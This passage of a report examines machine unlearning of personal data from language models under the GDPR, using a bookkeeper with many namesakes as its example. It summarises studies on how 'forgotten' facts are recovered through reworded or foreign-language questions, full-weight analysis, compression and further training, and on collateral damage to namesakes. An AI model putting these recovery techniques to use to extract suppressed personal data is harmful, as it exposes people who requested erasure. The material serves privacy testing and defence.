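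TOFU made methods comparable, but its invented authors are much easier to handle than real people. The model learns about them in one short period of training, from English text that the researchers have on file. No newspaper has written about them, and a request always covers everything about an author. TOFU's usefulness score also has no test for namesakes. It averages results on other invented authors, real authors and general facts, so a method could stop the model from answering questions about everyone else with a forgotten author's name without lowering the score, unless one of those people was in the test sets.

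FAME fills some of these gaps. It describes 1,000 invented actors and directors, 200 in each of five languages, with 20 facts about each person, including an address and a phone number. Researchers can remove a whole person or only some facts, so they can test a request like the bookkeeper's. Savelli and colleagues tried five methods on two small Llama 3.2 models. The table shows the results for removing whole people from the larger model, which has 3 billion parameters.

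| Model | Score on forgotten people | Score on retained people | Membership attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 49.2 | 49.8 | 0.90 |
| Retrained without the forgotten people | 29.2 | 53.5 | 0.51 |
| Further training on retained people only | 43.3 | 51.4 | 0.87 |
| Gradient ascent | 49.7 | 50.1 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 40.4 | 50.3 | 0.86 |
| Gradient ascent, holding other predictions close to the original | 40.8 | 49.3 | 0.85 |
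| Training to say "I don't know" | 32.4 | 50.4 | 0.87 |

The first two scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100. Even the retrained model gets 29 for people it never saw, because its answers repeat words from the question. The last column shows how well an attacker can tell whether a person was in the training data (0.5 is no better than guessing).

All five methods were at least seven times as fast as retraining, but none came close to the retrained model on the membership attack. Gradient ascent alone had no effect on this model. In the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, it lowered the score on forgotten people from 79.5 to 34.7, but it also lowered the score on retained people from 80.5 to 36.3.

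In the example answers, the retrained model gave a precise birth date for the invented Monica Hughes that was more than two years off. FAME counts this as ideal behavior, since a model never trained on data about her would have to guess. For a real person, the guess would be a new false statement, much like the wrong birthday that Max Schrems complained about. The model trained to say "I don't know" avoids this, but Savelli and colleagues note that its unusual replies reveal which people it once had data on. A company should still prefer the refusal for real people, and should make the model give the same reply about other private individuals.

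FAME does not test namesakes either. Every question includes the person's full name to avoid ambiguity, and Savelli and colleagues found no two people with the same full name in the samples they checked. Each person also appears in only one language, so the dataset can't show whether a fact removed in German survives in English. Savelli and colleagues cite earlier research that found unlearning does not always carry over between languages.

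### ERUF and the names of celebrities

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tried to remove real people from a model's weights. Their method, ERUF, first records the model's activations for prompts about one person and for prompts about others. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gives a direction that represents the person. A temporary component weakens the activations along that direction whenever they are unusually strong. The researchers then train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to reproduce the effect without the component.

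The researchers tested unlearning on 11 music acts, including Beyoncé and Queen, in models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. After unlearning, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters named the target in about 1% of its answers. The researchers also asked about the target indirectly, for instance through nicknames, descriptions, other languages and longer conversations. They counted a target as recovered if the answer named it or contained at least 15% of a list of associated keywords, or if the model gave associated words a probability of at least 2%.

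By that measure, ERUF cut recovery from 63.89% to 20.15%. Recovery still succeeded 33% of the time with questions in other languages and 34% with prompts that pressed the model to answer. Four competing methods left recovery between 54% and 75%, and three of them raised it above the untouched model's rate. On TOFU, ERUF scored 0.99 out of 1 for forgetting with no loss of usefulness, though this was a single run.

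The results varied sharply between models, so a company can't assume that a method that works on one will work on another. After unlearning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rarely named the target, but it gave words associated with that person 11 times their original probability at the start of its answers. In the 14-billion-parameter version, that probability fell to about a thirtieth of the original. The smallest DeepSeek model still named the target in 46% of answers.

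Mahmood and colleagues do not claim that their method deletes the information, and they warn that further training or better attacks might recover more of it. They ran their models in a compressed form on a single graphics processor. Most general test scores changed by about half a percentage point or less, but two fell by around four points. It also became harder to get answers about some related musicians who had not been targeted.

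Mahmood and colleagues judge forgetting both by how rarely the model writes the target's name and by how far the probability of associated words falls. Neither measure suits the bookkeeper, who wants clients to find him and objects only to the bankruptcy. One part of ERUF's training loss even penalizes the name directly. At each step of an answer it adds

−log(1 − total probability of the word pieces in the name)

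Penalizing the pieces of Beyoncé's name affects few other people. But thousands of Danes share the pieces of Jens Jensen's name, so the penalty could act like a name block inside the weights, at least for questions that resemble those in the forget set. However, leaving out the penalty in the 8-billion-parameter Llama raised the share of answers that named the target from 0 to 3.3%, and the probability of associated words from 7% of its original level to 128%.

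### Forgetting an identity without the original data

Fan and colleagues address erasure requests that arrive when the company no longer has the person's original data. Their system keeps a separate memory with one entry per person, made by averaging the numbers the model computes for that person's photographs. To remove someone, the system deletes their entry and briefly retrains the model with a single new photograph of that person and data about everyone else.

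The tests used image models that judge facial attributes or age groups, with erasure requests covering 5 to 50 people. The system was up to 54.8 times as fast as retraining, not counting the time to build the memory. In a test with 50 people, a membership attack scored 0.51, almost the same as guessing.

Fan and colleagues' model came close to a retrained model on one set of photographs but not on another. On a set of family photographs, the original model scored 86.2 at judging the age groups of five people it was due to forget, and a model retrained without them scored 50.9. Fan and colleagues' model still scored 82.0, although the membership attack against it did little better than chance, so passing one privacy test evidently doesn't mean that a model behaves as if it had never seen someone. On a set of celebrity photographs, their model scored 50.5 and the retrained one 50.1.

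None of this shows that the approach would work for a chatbot. The developer has to build the memory before any request arrives, and still needs the other people's data afterwards. The photographs also came with labels identifying the people in them. A newspaper article may identify its subject only as "Jens Jensen", so with text, someone would first have to work out which Jens Jensen each article is about. The memory's entries are also sensitive, and Fan and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct personal information from them.

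### How often removed facts come back

Facts that seem to be gone from a model can often be recovered, particularly by someone who has its weights. Hu and colleagues trained models from DeepSeek and Qwen on invented private details of 400 people, such as postcodes and years of birth, then applied five unlearning methods. They tested whether an auditor who had full access to the model and knew what a postcode looks like could recover the details.

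One version of gradient ascent got a forgetting score of 100% on the DeepSeek model, which produced nonsense when asked for a forgotten postcode. Hu and colleagues still recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes, because the training had pushed the correct characters so far down the model's ranking that their position identified them. The same analysis recovered nothing from a model that had never seen the postcodes. The percentage is rough because this part of the experiment covered only five people.

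Training the model to refuse also failed. On a scale where 0 means the information was fully recovered, the forgetting score for years of birth fell from 0.82 to 0.03 once the auditor checked for information behind the refusals. NPO was harder to reverse, but it had removed less to begin with, and traces of the postcodes remained.

Compression might also undo unlearning. Companies often store weights with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, and earlier research found that this partly restored unlearned information. In Hu and colleagues' tests, compression alone recovered little, but it helped recover more when combined with their other techniques. The risk therefore seems to depend on the kind of information, and a company should test the compressed version it ships.

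Further training is a more serious threat. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, describe earlier experiments in which researchers recovered forgotten facts by training a model on entirely different facts. This is possible because an answer can become less probable in many ways. A model can stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has lost the fact, or because it has become worse at handling capitals in general. In their example, the training step that removed Paris affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris sentence. Later training on other capitals would repair the general skill and could also restore the Paris answer.

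Their own method, CIR, identifies the patterns that many texts share and leaves them out when it computes the change to the weights. They tested it on hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. After further training meant to restore the knowledge, the remaining drop in accuracy was more than 30 times as large as with the best competing method. CIR also did about a thirtieth of the damage to the model's general performance, and took less than three seconds of processor time per fact.

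Sondej and Yang also found that forgetting lasted if it happened before general performance had dropped by 0.1%, while forgetting beyond that point was usually reversible. Other researchers had accepted a 5% drop. These results concern technical knowledge, so they may not carry over to facts about people. But they suggest that even without an attacker, the company might accidentally restore the model's knowledge of the bookkeeper's bankruptcy if it later trained the model on other Danish business news.

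| What happens after unlearning | What came back | Who or what the test covered |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect or reworded questions | 20% recovery with ERUF, 54–75% with four other methods | 11 music acts |
| Completing a text instead of answering a question | About 20 points more for frequent facts than for rare ones | Invented biographies in a very small model |
| Examination with full access to the model | Nearly 97% of postcodes for one method | Five invented people |
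| Compression alone | Little | Invented private details |
| Further training on other facts | Most of the knowledge with older methods, far less with CIR | Hazardous knowledge |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the threats. An ordinary user of a closed chatbot can carry out only the first two, and perhaps not even the second. A method that fails under full examination may be good enough for the bookkeeper, whose clients type simple questions, but it would not be enough for a woman whose violent former husband could download the model.

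### Where unlearning does more than a filter

A developer that publishes its weights cannot make users run a filter alongside them, but unlearning at least makes the information harder to recover. A developer that uses ERUF's adapter for this should merge it into the weights before release, because users could leave out a separate file.

Unlearning also helps when one model runs in many products. A change to the weights reaches every product that switches to the new version, whereas OpenAI's early name blocks covered only its own apps. The change also spares each operator from storing the bookkeeper's profile.

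Removing a person from a model's weights does not change copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing a corrected version may even draw attention to the removal, since Xu and colleagues warn that comparing two versions of a model can reveal what the developer removed. Handling many requests together, along with other updates, should make each one harder to identify.

The remedies OpenAI is known to have offered individual complainants are name filters and a promise to keep their data out of future training runs. Neither removes anything from the weights of a current model.

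### Where a filter does more than unlearning

Unlearning doesn't stop a model from finding information through web search. In the invented audit, perfect unlearning would prevent the 12 mentions of the bankruptcy that came from the weights, but not most of the 210 that appeared with search on. Xu and colleagues similarly note that caches, stored documents and saved memories can bring the information back after the weights are changed.

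Invented statements, such as the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, pose a different problem because they have no training text behind them to remove. Kim and colleagues still count a false statement as a proper target if the model repeats it consistently, since users will see it whatever its origin. Unlearning could then make the murder story less probable. But it wouldn't give the model anything true to say instead, and the retrained model's answer about Monica Hughes shows how easily a model can make up something else.

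Knowledge editing may work better when the complaint is that a fact is wrong. It makes a targeted change to the weights to replace one association with another, such as Schrems's wrong birthday with the right one. Xu and colleagues caution that an edit is evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested whether the old answer is still there.

A filter is also quicker to apply and undo. ERUF took about 15 hours on one graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, not counting the testing a public release would need. If the company finds it has acted on the wrong Jens Jensen, it can correct a filter in minutes. After unlearning, it would have to go back to an earlier version of the weights and repeat every change it had made since.

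## How unlearning one person affects others

Suppose the company trains its model to forget the 2009 bankruptcy, and the bookkeeper is satisfied with the result. The update may also have changed what the model writes about people who made no request. If the training ties the change to the words "Jens Jensen", it affects everyone with that name. A change aimed at one person can also affect another whose internal representation in the model is similar, even when their names and lives have nothing in common.

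No published experiment seems to have measured how unlearning one person affects a namesake. Conclusions about the teacher and the planning director therefore have to come from experiments with invented people, brands, medical terms and a space shuttle.

### Why the change spreads

In a simplified picture, a layer of the model multiplies its incoming activations, a, by its weights, W. Training on one word of the forget set changes the weights by a multiple of g aᵀ, where g is the gradient, which records how the layer's output affects the loss. If another sentence reaches the same layer with activations b, the layer's output for that sentence moves by

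ΔW b = −η g (a · b)

where η is the size of the training step. The product a · b is large when the two sets of activations are alike, so the update also changes the model's response to similar sentences.

Sondej and Yang found that activations are often very similar, which is why unlearning the capital of France also disrupted the capital of Spain in their example. They used a third fact, the capital of Italy, to find the rows and columns of the weight matrix through which the disruption spread. Leaving those out of the update reduced the damage to the Spanish fact from 33% to 5% of the effect on a reworded version of the French fact.

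"Jens Jensen, a bookkeeper from Aarhus" and "Jens Jensen, a teacher from Odense" share a name and a sentence pattern. When a model unlearns one of them, the shared pattern alone may cause much of the harm to the other. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that performance dropped most on questions worded like those in the forget set, and suggest that wording may matter more than subject or relationship.

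In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both images and text on facts about 60 invented people, then made them forget five. With one method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on direct questions about the five fell from 99% to 14%, but its accuracy on the other 55 also fell, from 100% to 64%. Another method, NPO, preserved accuracy on the other 55, but the model still correctly answered 97% of the questions about the five.

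### When the update attaches to the name

The closest evidence on shared names comes from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, in which Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a small Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. In one version of the experiment, "Challenger" appeared in the forget set but not in the retain set. The researchers then asked the model about other things called Challenger, including an ocean trench and a Dodge car.

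Five of the six methods lowered accuracy on such questions from 70% to between 42% and 64%. The sixth, the researchers' own JensUn++, kept it at 70%. After unlearning with RMU, which pushes activations in a random direction, the model produced gibberish in all ten examples the researchers examined closely. It gave plausible answers again when they wrote "challenger" with a small c, so RMU had in effect built a name block into the weights.

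Unlearning did even more damage to the model's knowledge of facts about the shuttle that were unrelated to the disaster. The original model correctly answered 44% of the questions about these facts, but after unlearning with four of the six methods, including JensUn++, it answered none correctly. In the bookkeeper's case, a chatbot would similarly forget his firm along with his bankruptcy.

Some researchers have deliberately targeted names. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) tests the removal of personal information by removing the first name "Julien" from a model, although many people share that name. Suppressing a name may also do little for the person who requested erasure. *ShadowBench* (2026) found that after a Qwen model unlearned well-known people, it recalled less about them when asked directly but kept many of the associations around them. If a bookkeeper asked for a bankruptcy to be erased, an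 update like that could stop the model from answering questions about a teacher with the same name and still let users find the bankruptcy indirectly.

### Measuring hidden overlap

A model represents far more people and things than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so their representations overlap. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this overlap between any two entities, which can be people, companies, places or concepts.

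They first put both names into the same set of short texts, so that differences in wording don't affect the comparison. They run the texts through the model, read the activations at the name's tokens in every layer, and average them over the texts. This gives one list of numbers, h, for each entity in each layer.

Raw activations all point in roughly the same direction, so almost any two entities would look similar. Li and colleagues correct for this by whitening, which rescales the numbers so that the directions in which all entities vary most no longer dominate:

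h̃ = C^(−1/2) h

Here C is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representations vary across all the entities compared. Suppose two entities have representations (100, 1) and (100, −1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.9998. If the first number typically varies by 100 and the second by 1, and they vary independently, whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose similarity is 0. Li and colleagues count two entities as overlapping if their whitened similarity reaches 0.9 in at least one layer.

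This measure doesn't work for namesakes. The same name in the same text produces the same activations, so the bookkeeper and the director would score exactly 1 in every layer, no matter how well the model distinguishes them elsewhere. Adding "who keeps books in Aarhus" after the name would not help, because these models process text from left to right and later words can't affect the activations at the name. The company would have to put the description first, as in "the Aarhus bookkeeper Jens Jensen".

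### Damage to entities nobody asked to remove

Li and colleagues chose entities that overlapped strongly with certain targets, unlearned only those entities, and checked what the model still knew about the targets. The targets came from three collections, covering general facts, medical terms and social groups. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average grades before and after gradient ascent.

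| Model and subject | Targets nobody asked to remove | Entities requested | Unrelated entities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), general facts | 0.84 → 0.50 | 0.83 → 0.38 | 0.76 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1, medical terms | 0.83 → 0.51 | 0.81 → 0.52 | 0.74 → 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1, social groups | 0.85 → 0.28 | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), general facts | 0.84 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.67 | 0.73 → 0.65 |
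| Qwen 2.5, medical terms | 0.93 → 0.68 | 0.83 → 0.72 | 0.74 → 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5, social groups | 0.90 → 0.62 | 0.82 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.68 |

In four of the six rows, the targets lost more than the entities the researchers were trying to remove. The answers often stayed fluent, but one damaged model described a child as a web framework and Australia as a science fiction film. A reviewer comparing names would rarely have spotted the risk, because the labels of overlapping pairs scored only 0.07 out of 1 for shared spelling.

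These figures come from entities selected for their overlap. When the researchers unlearned the same number of randomly chosen entities instead, the targets lost 0.05 on average rather than 0.33. Forgetting the bookkeeper would therefore probably have little effect on a typical stranger, though it could have a large effect on someone whose representation overlaps heavily with the bookkeeper's. The experiments did not focus on private people, whose representations may overlap differently.

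The damage can increase when a company processes many erasure requests together. In a test with Llama on social groups, unlearning one overlapping entity lowered the target's grade by 0.12, and unlearning sixteen lowered it by 0.42. The company should therefore test the effect of the whole batch.

Someone could make a legitimate-looking erasure request to damage what the model knows about somebody else. The company would confirm that the requested information was gone and not notice the damage. The risk is smaller for erasure requests than in the experiments, because people can demand erasure only of data about themselves, which limits what they can choose to remove. Identity checks help, as does testing what the model knows about people outside the request.

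### Repairing the damage

Li and colleagues' defense, SAUP, adds a step before and after unlearning without changing the unlearning method. Before unlearning, the company compares the request with a list of entities it wants to protect and flags those that overlap. Afterwards, it trains the model to restore its knowledge of the flagged entities while still suppressing its knowledge of the requested ones. This training also separates the representations of the two groups and rehearses unrelated knowledge.

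Restoring one entity can revive the other. If g_V is the gradient for the flagged entity and g_U is the gradient that would restore the requested one, SAUP replaces g_V with

g_V − max(0, (g_V · g_U) ÷ ‖g_U‖²) × g_U

This removes the part of the repair that points toward the unwanted information. If the two gradients don't point the same way, nothing changes.

The repair worked best for social groups in Llama. After gradient ascent, the targets recovered from 0.28 to 0.78, while the requested entities rose only from 0.38 to 0.46. But with NPO on general facts, the requested entities rose from 0.29 to 0.59, which undid more than half of the forgetting and would give a requester reason to object.

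Questioning the model after unlearning is a less reliable way to find out whom the unlearning harmed. In tests with Llama and NPO, asking one question per entity missed 25–35% of the flagged targets, depending on the subject, and asking three missed 5–18%.

The standard form of SAUP can't protect a namesake, because it would have to push the representation of "Jens Jensen" away from itself, which is impossible. It might work if descriptions were placed before the names, but the company would then need a list of namesakes and correct answers about them.

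### Predicting the damage beforehand

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) asked whether a company could spot a risky request before changing the model. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and unlearned 100 sets of 50 passages. For each set, they measured the damage to the unlearned passages, to other passages on the same topic, and to passages on other topics.

They measured perplexity, which rises as the model assigns a text lower probability. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. The order was the same for every model and method they tried, but the gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL, raised perplexity on the forget set by at most 65%.

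Perplexity overstates the damage a user would see. After unlearning with gradient ascent, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics.

To predict damage, the researchers trained simple statistical models on 80 features of the texts, such as their length and variety. The models estimated the ratio

ρ = log(rise in perplexity on other texts) ÷ log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

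A ratio of 0 means the other texts were unharmed, and 1 means they were harmed as much as the forget set. On topics held out of training, the best predictor for each combination of model and method explained 58–89% of the variation. Picking the best predictor afterwards inflates these figures, and another predictor explained only 26% in one case. The paper's rank correlations also conflict. In the text, they are up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86–0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, but a table for Llama gives 0.54–0.59, apparently under the same test. Such a forecast can help staff decide what to check first, but it shouldn't be used to declare a request safe.

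The most useful single feature for predicting damage was the distance in average meaning between the forget set and the other texts. This could mislead a company about namesakes. If a chemistry teacher shares a name with someone in a bankruptcy report, the teacher's school page is still far in meaning from the report, so the method would probably predict little damage. None of its comparisons between the two sets counts shared names.

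### What can happen to a namesake

The mildest outcome is that the model stops giving information about the namesake. If the company trains its model to refuse questions about the bookkeeper, the model may refuse questions about every Jens Jensen. It may instead keep answering questions about them but get the facts wrong.

The worst outcome is that the model attributes the bankruptcy to the namesake. Training could weaken the link between "bookkeeper in Aarhus" and "bankrupt" while leaving a link between "Jens Jensen" and "bankrupt". The model would then pass a test that asked only about the bookkeeper, but it would describe the planning director as bankrupt. A related error occurs in knowledge editing. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes edits that were meant to change only which entity a model recognized in a picture. After the edits,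 models asked in text about the original entity named the replacement.

| Harm to the namesake | What a user might see | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| He becomes unknown | The chatbot says it can't verify anything about the teacher | After one method (JensUn), "No" intruded into 6 of 10 answers about other things called Challenger |
| The chatbot describes him wrongly | The teacher becomes a dentist | After NPO, the model said that Chevrolet, then Pontiac, made the Dodge Challenger |
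| He inherits the requester's facts | The planning director went bankrupt in 2009 | After NPO, the disaster appeared in 2 of 10 answers that had nothing to do with it |

The first two columns are inferences from the third. They show what could plausibly happen to a person, but not how often.

### Who bears the harm

A name block affects everyone with the name equally, but damage to the weights probably does not. Rare facts are easier to unlearn than frequent ones, so the model is more likely to lose facts about the teacher, who has one school page, than about the planning director, who has 200 press reports. Staff are also more likely to notice an error about the director.

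The harm also accumulates with each request. If a model unlearned the data of 10,000 of Denmark's 6 million residents, chosen at random, about five would be named Jens Jensen (2,816 ÷ 600 ≈ 4.7). Blocking a name a second time changes nothing, but each new round of unlearning could further harm the remaining Jens Jensens. Someone with a unique name would not face this risk.

Communities with few surnames are therefore likely to suffer most. More than two in five South Koreans are named Kim, Lee or Park, and Nguyen is by far the most common surname in Vietnam. The number of people who share a full name also depends on how varied first names are. Writing names in the Latin alphabet creates more namesakes. Several different Chinese names become "Zhang Wei" in English text, so a model trained mostly on English may confuse people whose names look different in Chinese. A company that tested its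 method only on people with distinctive English names would miss much of this harm.

### Putting namesakes in the retain set

The obvious protection is to add questions about the teacher and the director to the retain set. Examples close to the forget set seem to protect better than general ones. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, models scored slightly higher on neighboring knowledge when the retain set covered related subjects rather than general Wikipedia text, for instance 0.58 instead of 0.56.

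But a retain set may protect only what it contains. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, proved for a simple statistical model that the extra error from gradient ascent grows with the square of an example's similarity to the forgotten one. An example with a similarity of 0.9 would have nine times as much extra error as one with 0.3. In a related model, training on every retained example corrected the errors on those examples but left errors on similar ones outside the set. If the company listed the teacher's school but not the textbook he wrote, unlearning might still damage what the model knows about the textbook.

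Peleg and colleagues saw something similar in a language model. In the run without other uses of "Challenger", the model memorized the retain set: NPO raised accuracy on the retain questions from 28% to 77%, while accuracy on new questions about equally close subjects fell from 36% to 21%. If the retain set described a private teacher, another person's erasure request would have led the company to teach its model more about him.

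Protecting the examples most closely related to the forgotten data can also weaken the removal. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) found this in an image classifier when those examples were protected from the start, so its method protects only distant ones in the first stage.

The retain set could be very large. *Opt-Out* (2024) built a dataset for removing 20 well-known entities, with 90,954 retain examples about 144 neighbors, or about 632 per neighbor. At that rate, covering the bookkeeper's 2,815 Danish namesakes would take nearly 1.8 million examples, most of them about private people with no Wikipedia page. *CURaTE* (2026) argues that collecting retain sets is too slow for urgent requests and proposes a method that needs none.

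The GDPR does not clearly forbid a small retain set of this kind. The company could argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping its answers about the director accurate, and his public work is easy to document. The argument is weaker for the teacher, because the company would have to find him, collect facts about him and keep them for the next round of unlearning, though he never asked it to.

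The company may not need much of this. Peleg and colleagues later trained JensUn++ with a broader retain set, then left out the questions about unrelated things called Challenger, and accuracy on such questions did not fall. They suggest this was because other retain questions, about the shuttle itself, already contained the word. By analogy, the company could start with uncontested facts about the bookkeeper himself, such as his firm and his town. Training on these would keep the model from treating the name "Jens Jensen" alone as what it has to forget, and they concern someone who has asked the company to act.

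The company could then add a few questions about the director's public work. For private namesakes, it could invent stand-ins, such as a vet named Jens Jensen in Ribe, and train the model to respond to questions about them as it did before unlearning. JensUn++ does this with its retain examples, training the model to match the original model's output rather than the correct answers. Nobody seems to have tested stand-ins for namesakes. Because the name is so common, the company should first check that Ribe has no real vet called Jens Jensen.

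## Testing the result and keeping it in force

Under CNIL's guidance, a controller that answers a request with a filter must show that the filter works. Unlearning needs the same kind of proof, because nobody can tell by looking at the weights whether the bankruptcy is gone. Staff can test any remedy by asking the system the same questions before and after the change and comparing the answers. They should run both versions in the same week, since a change in the web search index could otherwise explain the difference.

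### Four sets of questions

| Set | Example for the bookkeeper's request | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| The requester by name | "Is Jens Jensen in Aarhus a reliable bookkeeper?" | The bankruptcy still appears |
| The requester without the name | "Which small accounting firms in Aarhus failed in 2009?" | The bankruptcy appears by another route |
| The namesake set | "What subject does Jens Jensen in Odense teach?" | The system refuses, or gets a namesake wrong |
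| Unrelated people | "Who is the mayor of Ribe's neighboring municipality?" | The remedy has damaged the system generally |

A remedy can do well on the first set and fail the second. When Mahmood and colleagues tested an unlearning method called ReGLU, the model named the target in only 1.5% of its answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers used indirect and rephrased questions, they recovered the target 72% of the time, up from 64% before unlearning. Their indirect questions, which included descriptions, masked names and other languages, are a good template for the second set.

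The namesake set should include the teacher, the planning director, and the people the system is most likely to mistake for the requester, such as other bookkeepers named Jensen. Each question needs an answer that staff can check against a public source. "Who is Jens Jensen?" belongs in both the first set and the namesake set, because the answer may reveal the bankruptcy, leave out the director, or both.

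ReGLU also shows why the fourth set is necessary. It raised the model's perplexity on harmless text by 51%, which neither of the first two sets would have revealed. General benchmarks are a poor substitute because their scores can stay high after unlearning has corrupted a good deal of knowledge, according to earlier research cited by Su and colleagues. Su and colleagues also found that some topics caused wider damage than others when removed, even with the same method and settings, so a good result for one request doesn't guarantee a good result for the next.

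The engineers who build the remedy should not see the test questions. Otherwise they may tune the filter or choose the forget set to fit the wording of those questions.

### What to count

The test produces three main figures:

leak rate = answers that reveal the suppressed information about the requester ÷ all answers to questions about him

namesake refusal rate = namesake questions that the system doesn't answer ÷ all namesake questions

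namesake error rate = answers that say something false about a namesake ÷ namesake questions that the system does answer

Any answer from which a reader could learn of the requester's bankruptcy counts as a leak, including "he has since settled his debts." Refusals include error messages, claims not to know the person, and answers that leave him out. Staff should separately count errors that attribute the bankruptcy to a namesake, because these do the most harm.

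Each figure should be compared with its value from before the change. A chatbot may already decline 2% of questions about private people, and the remedy didn't cause those refusals. The company should also check the chatbot's answers about the bookkeeper himself. If they no longer mention his firm, the company has blocked too much information about him.

### How many questions are enough

By the formula from the first audit, the chance of seeing no leak in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, where p is the true leak rate. That chance falls to 5% when

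p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If 300 trials produce no leaks, the company can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. One leak raises the bound to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

Whether a 1% leak rate is low enough depends on the request. If 50 clients a year each ask the chatbot about the bookkeeper once, there is a nearly 40% chance that at least one of them reads about the bankruptcy. That risk is probably acceptable for him, but it isn't for a woman hiding from a violent former husband. Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a leak.

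The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same question are not fully independent. If staff ask 30 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction divides the 300 trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. That leaves the equivalent of 107 trials and a bound of 2.8%. Asking 300 different questions once each is better, but the bound still holds only for the kinds of question in the set.

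Detecting harm to namesakes takes more questions, because the company has to compare two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ with the usual 5% significance test, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 5% requires 7.84 × 0.0671 ÷ 0.0009, or about 585 questions for each version. With 100 questions each, the test would detect that rise about one time in five at best. Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the number needed, because staff can then look only at questions where the outcome changed. If 4% of questions went from answered to refused and 1% went the other way, about 435 questions would be enough.

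The company should ask the model at least ten questions about each person who closely resembles the requester, and investigate any case with three or more refusals, because an average refusal rate can hide one person the model always refuses to discuss. With ten questions, three or more refusals would occur less than once in a thousand tests if the true refusal rate is 2%, and about 95% of the time if it is 50%.

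The following results are invented. They assume 300 questions in each of the first two sets and 600 in each of the others.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leak rate, questions with his name | 126 of 300 (42%) | 0 of 300 |
| Leak rate, questions without his name | 54 of 300 (18%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Namesake refusal rate | 12 of 600 (2%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Namesake error rate | 29 of 588 (4.9%) | 14 of 570 (2.5%) |
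| Refusals about unrelated people | 9 of 600 (1.5%) | 10 of 600 (1.7%) |

The bankruptcy still appears when users leave out the name (second row), so a company that tested only the first row would wrongly conclude that the erasure had worked. With six leaks in 300, the true rate could be almost 4%. The lower error rate for namesakes may only mean that the system stopped answering the questions it used to get wrong, since it made 15 fewer errors but gave 18 more refusals. The refusal rate for unrelated people stayed steady, which suggests that the extra refusals come from the shared name.

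One such test requires 3,600 answers. A language model can sort them, and staff can read every answer it flags and a sample of the rest. If there are thousands of requests, the company can run the unrelated set once per release and test a random sample of requests in full. If it samples 300 and all of them pass, the formula for leaks gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of failing requests. The company should still test every request that involves physical danger in full.

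### What has to stay in force

A remedy that passes in March can fail in April without anyone touching it.

| What changes | How the remedy fails | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases a new model | The training data still included the 2009 article, or the filter misses the new model's wording | Exclude the article from training and repeat the full test before release |
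| The search index changes | The newspaper moves the article, or another site copies it | Look regularly for the article's text as well as its address |
| Developers reach the model through another interface | The filter runs only in the company's own app, as OpenAI's early name blocks did | Run the filter behind every interface and test each one |
| A customer fine-tunes a copy | The copy predates the unlearning, or the extra training brings the fact back | Supply the new version and have the customer test the result |
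| People download the weights | The old file keeps working, with no filter | Publish a corrected version and tell recipients as far as possible |

Filters sit outside the model, so someone has to be responsible for them in every product. CNIL expects the model's provider to ensure that they are in place, whether the provider or its customers apply them. The provider should also give businesses that deploy the model the means to apply them. In a report on how organizations handle erasure, the EDPB (2026) advises controllers to set clear deadlines and steps, and to assign responsibility for handling and recording requests. For a chatbot, that record should list the products and model versions that the remedy covers, and when it was last tested on each.

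Between releases, a small weekly test is enough to catch a large failure. If a change to the index makes 10% of answers leak, a 20-question test has an 88% chance of detecting it in the first week.

Some developers keep training their models on new data, so those models never reach a final version. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that each version depends on its predecessors, so an erasure request about one affects every version after it. The developer must either repeat the remedy for each later version or go back to an earlier version and lose the training done since.

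### Telling recipients: Articles 17(2) and 19

The bookkeeper wrote to one company, but other companies may run the same model. Two provisions of the GDPR require a controller to notify others. When a controller corrects, erases or restricts data, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient to whom it has disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If a controller has made the data public and must erase it, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of the request, considering the available technology and the cost.

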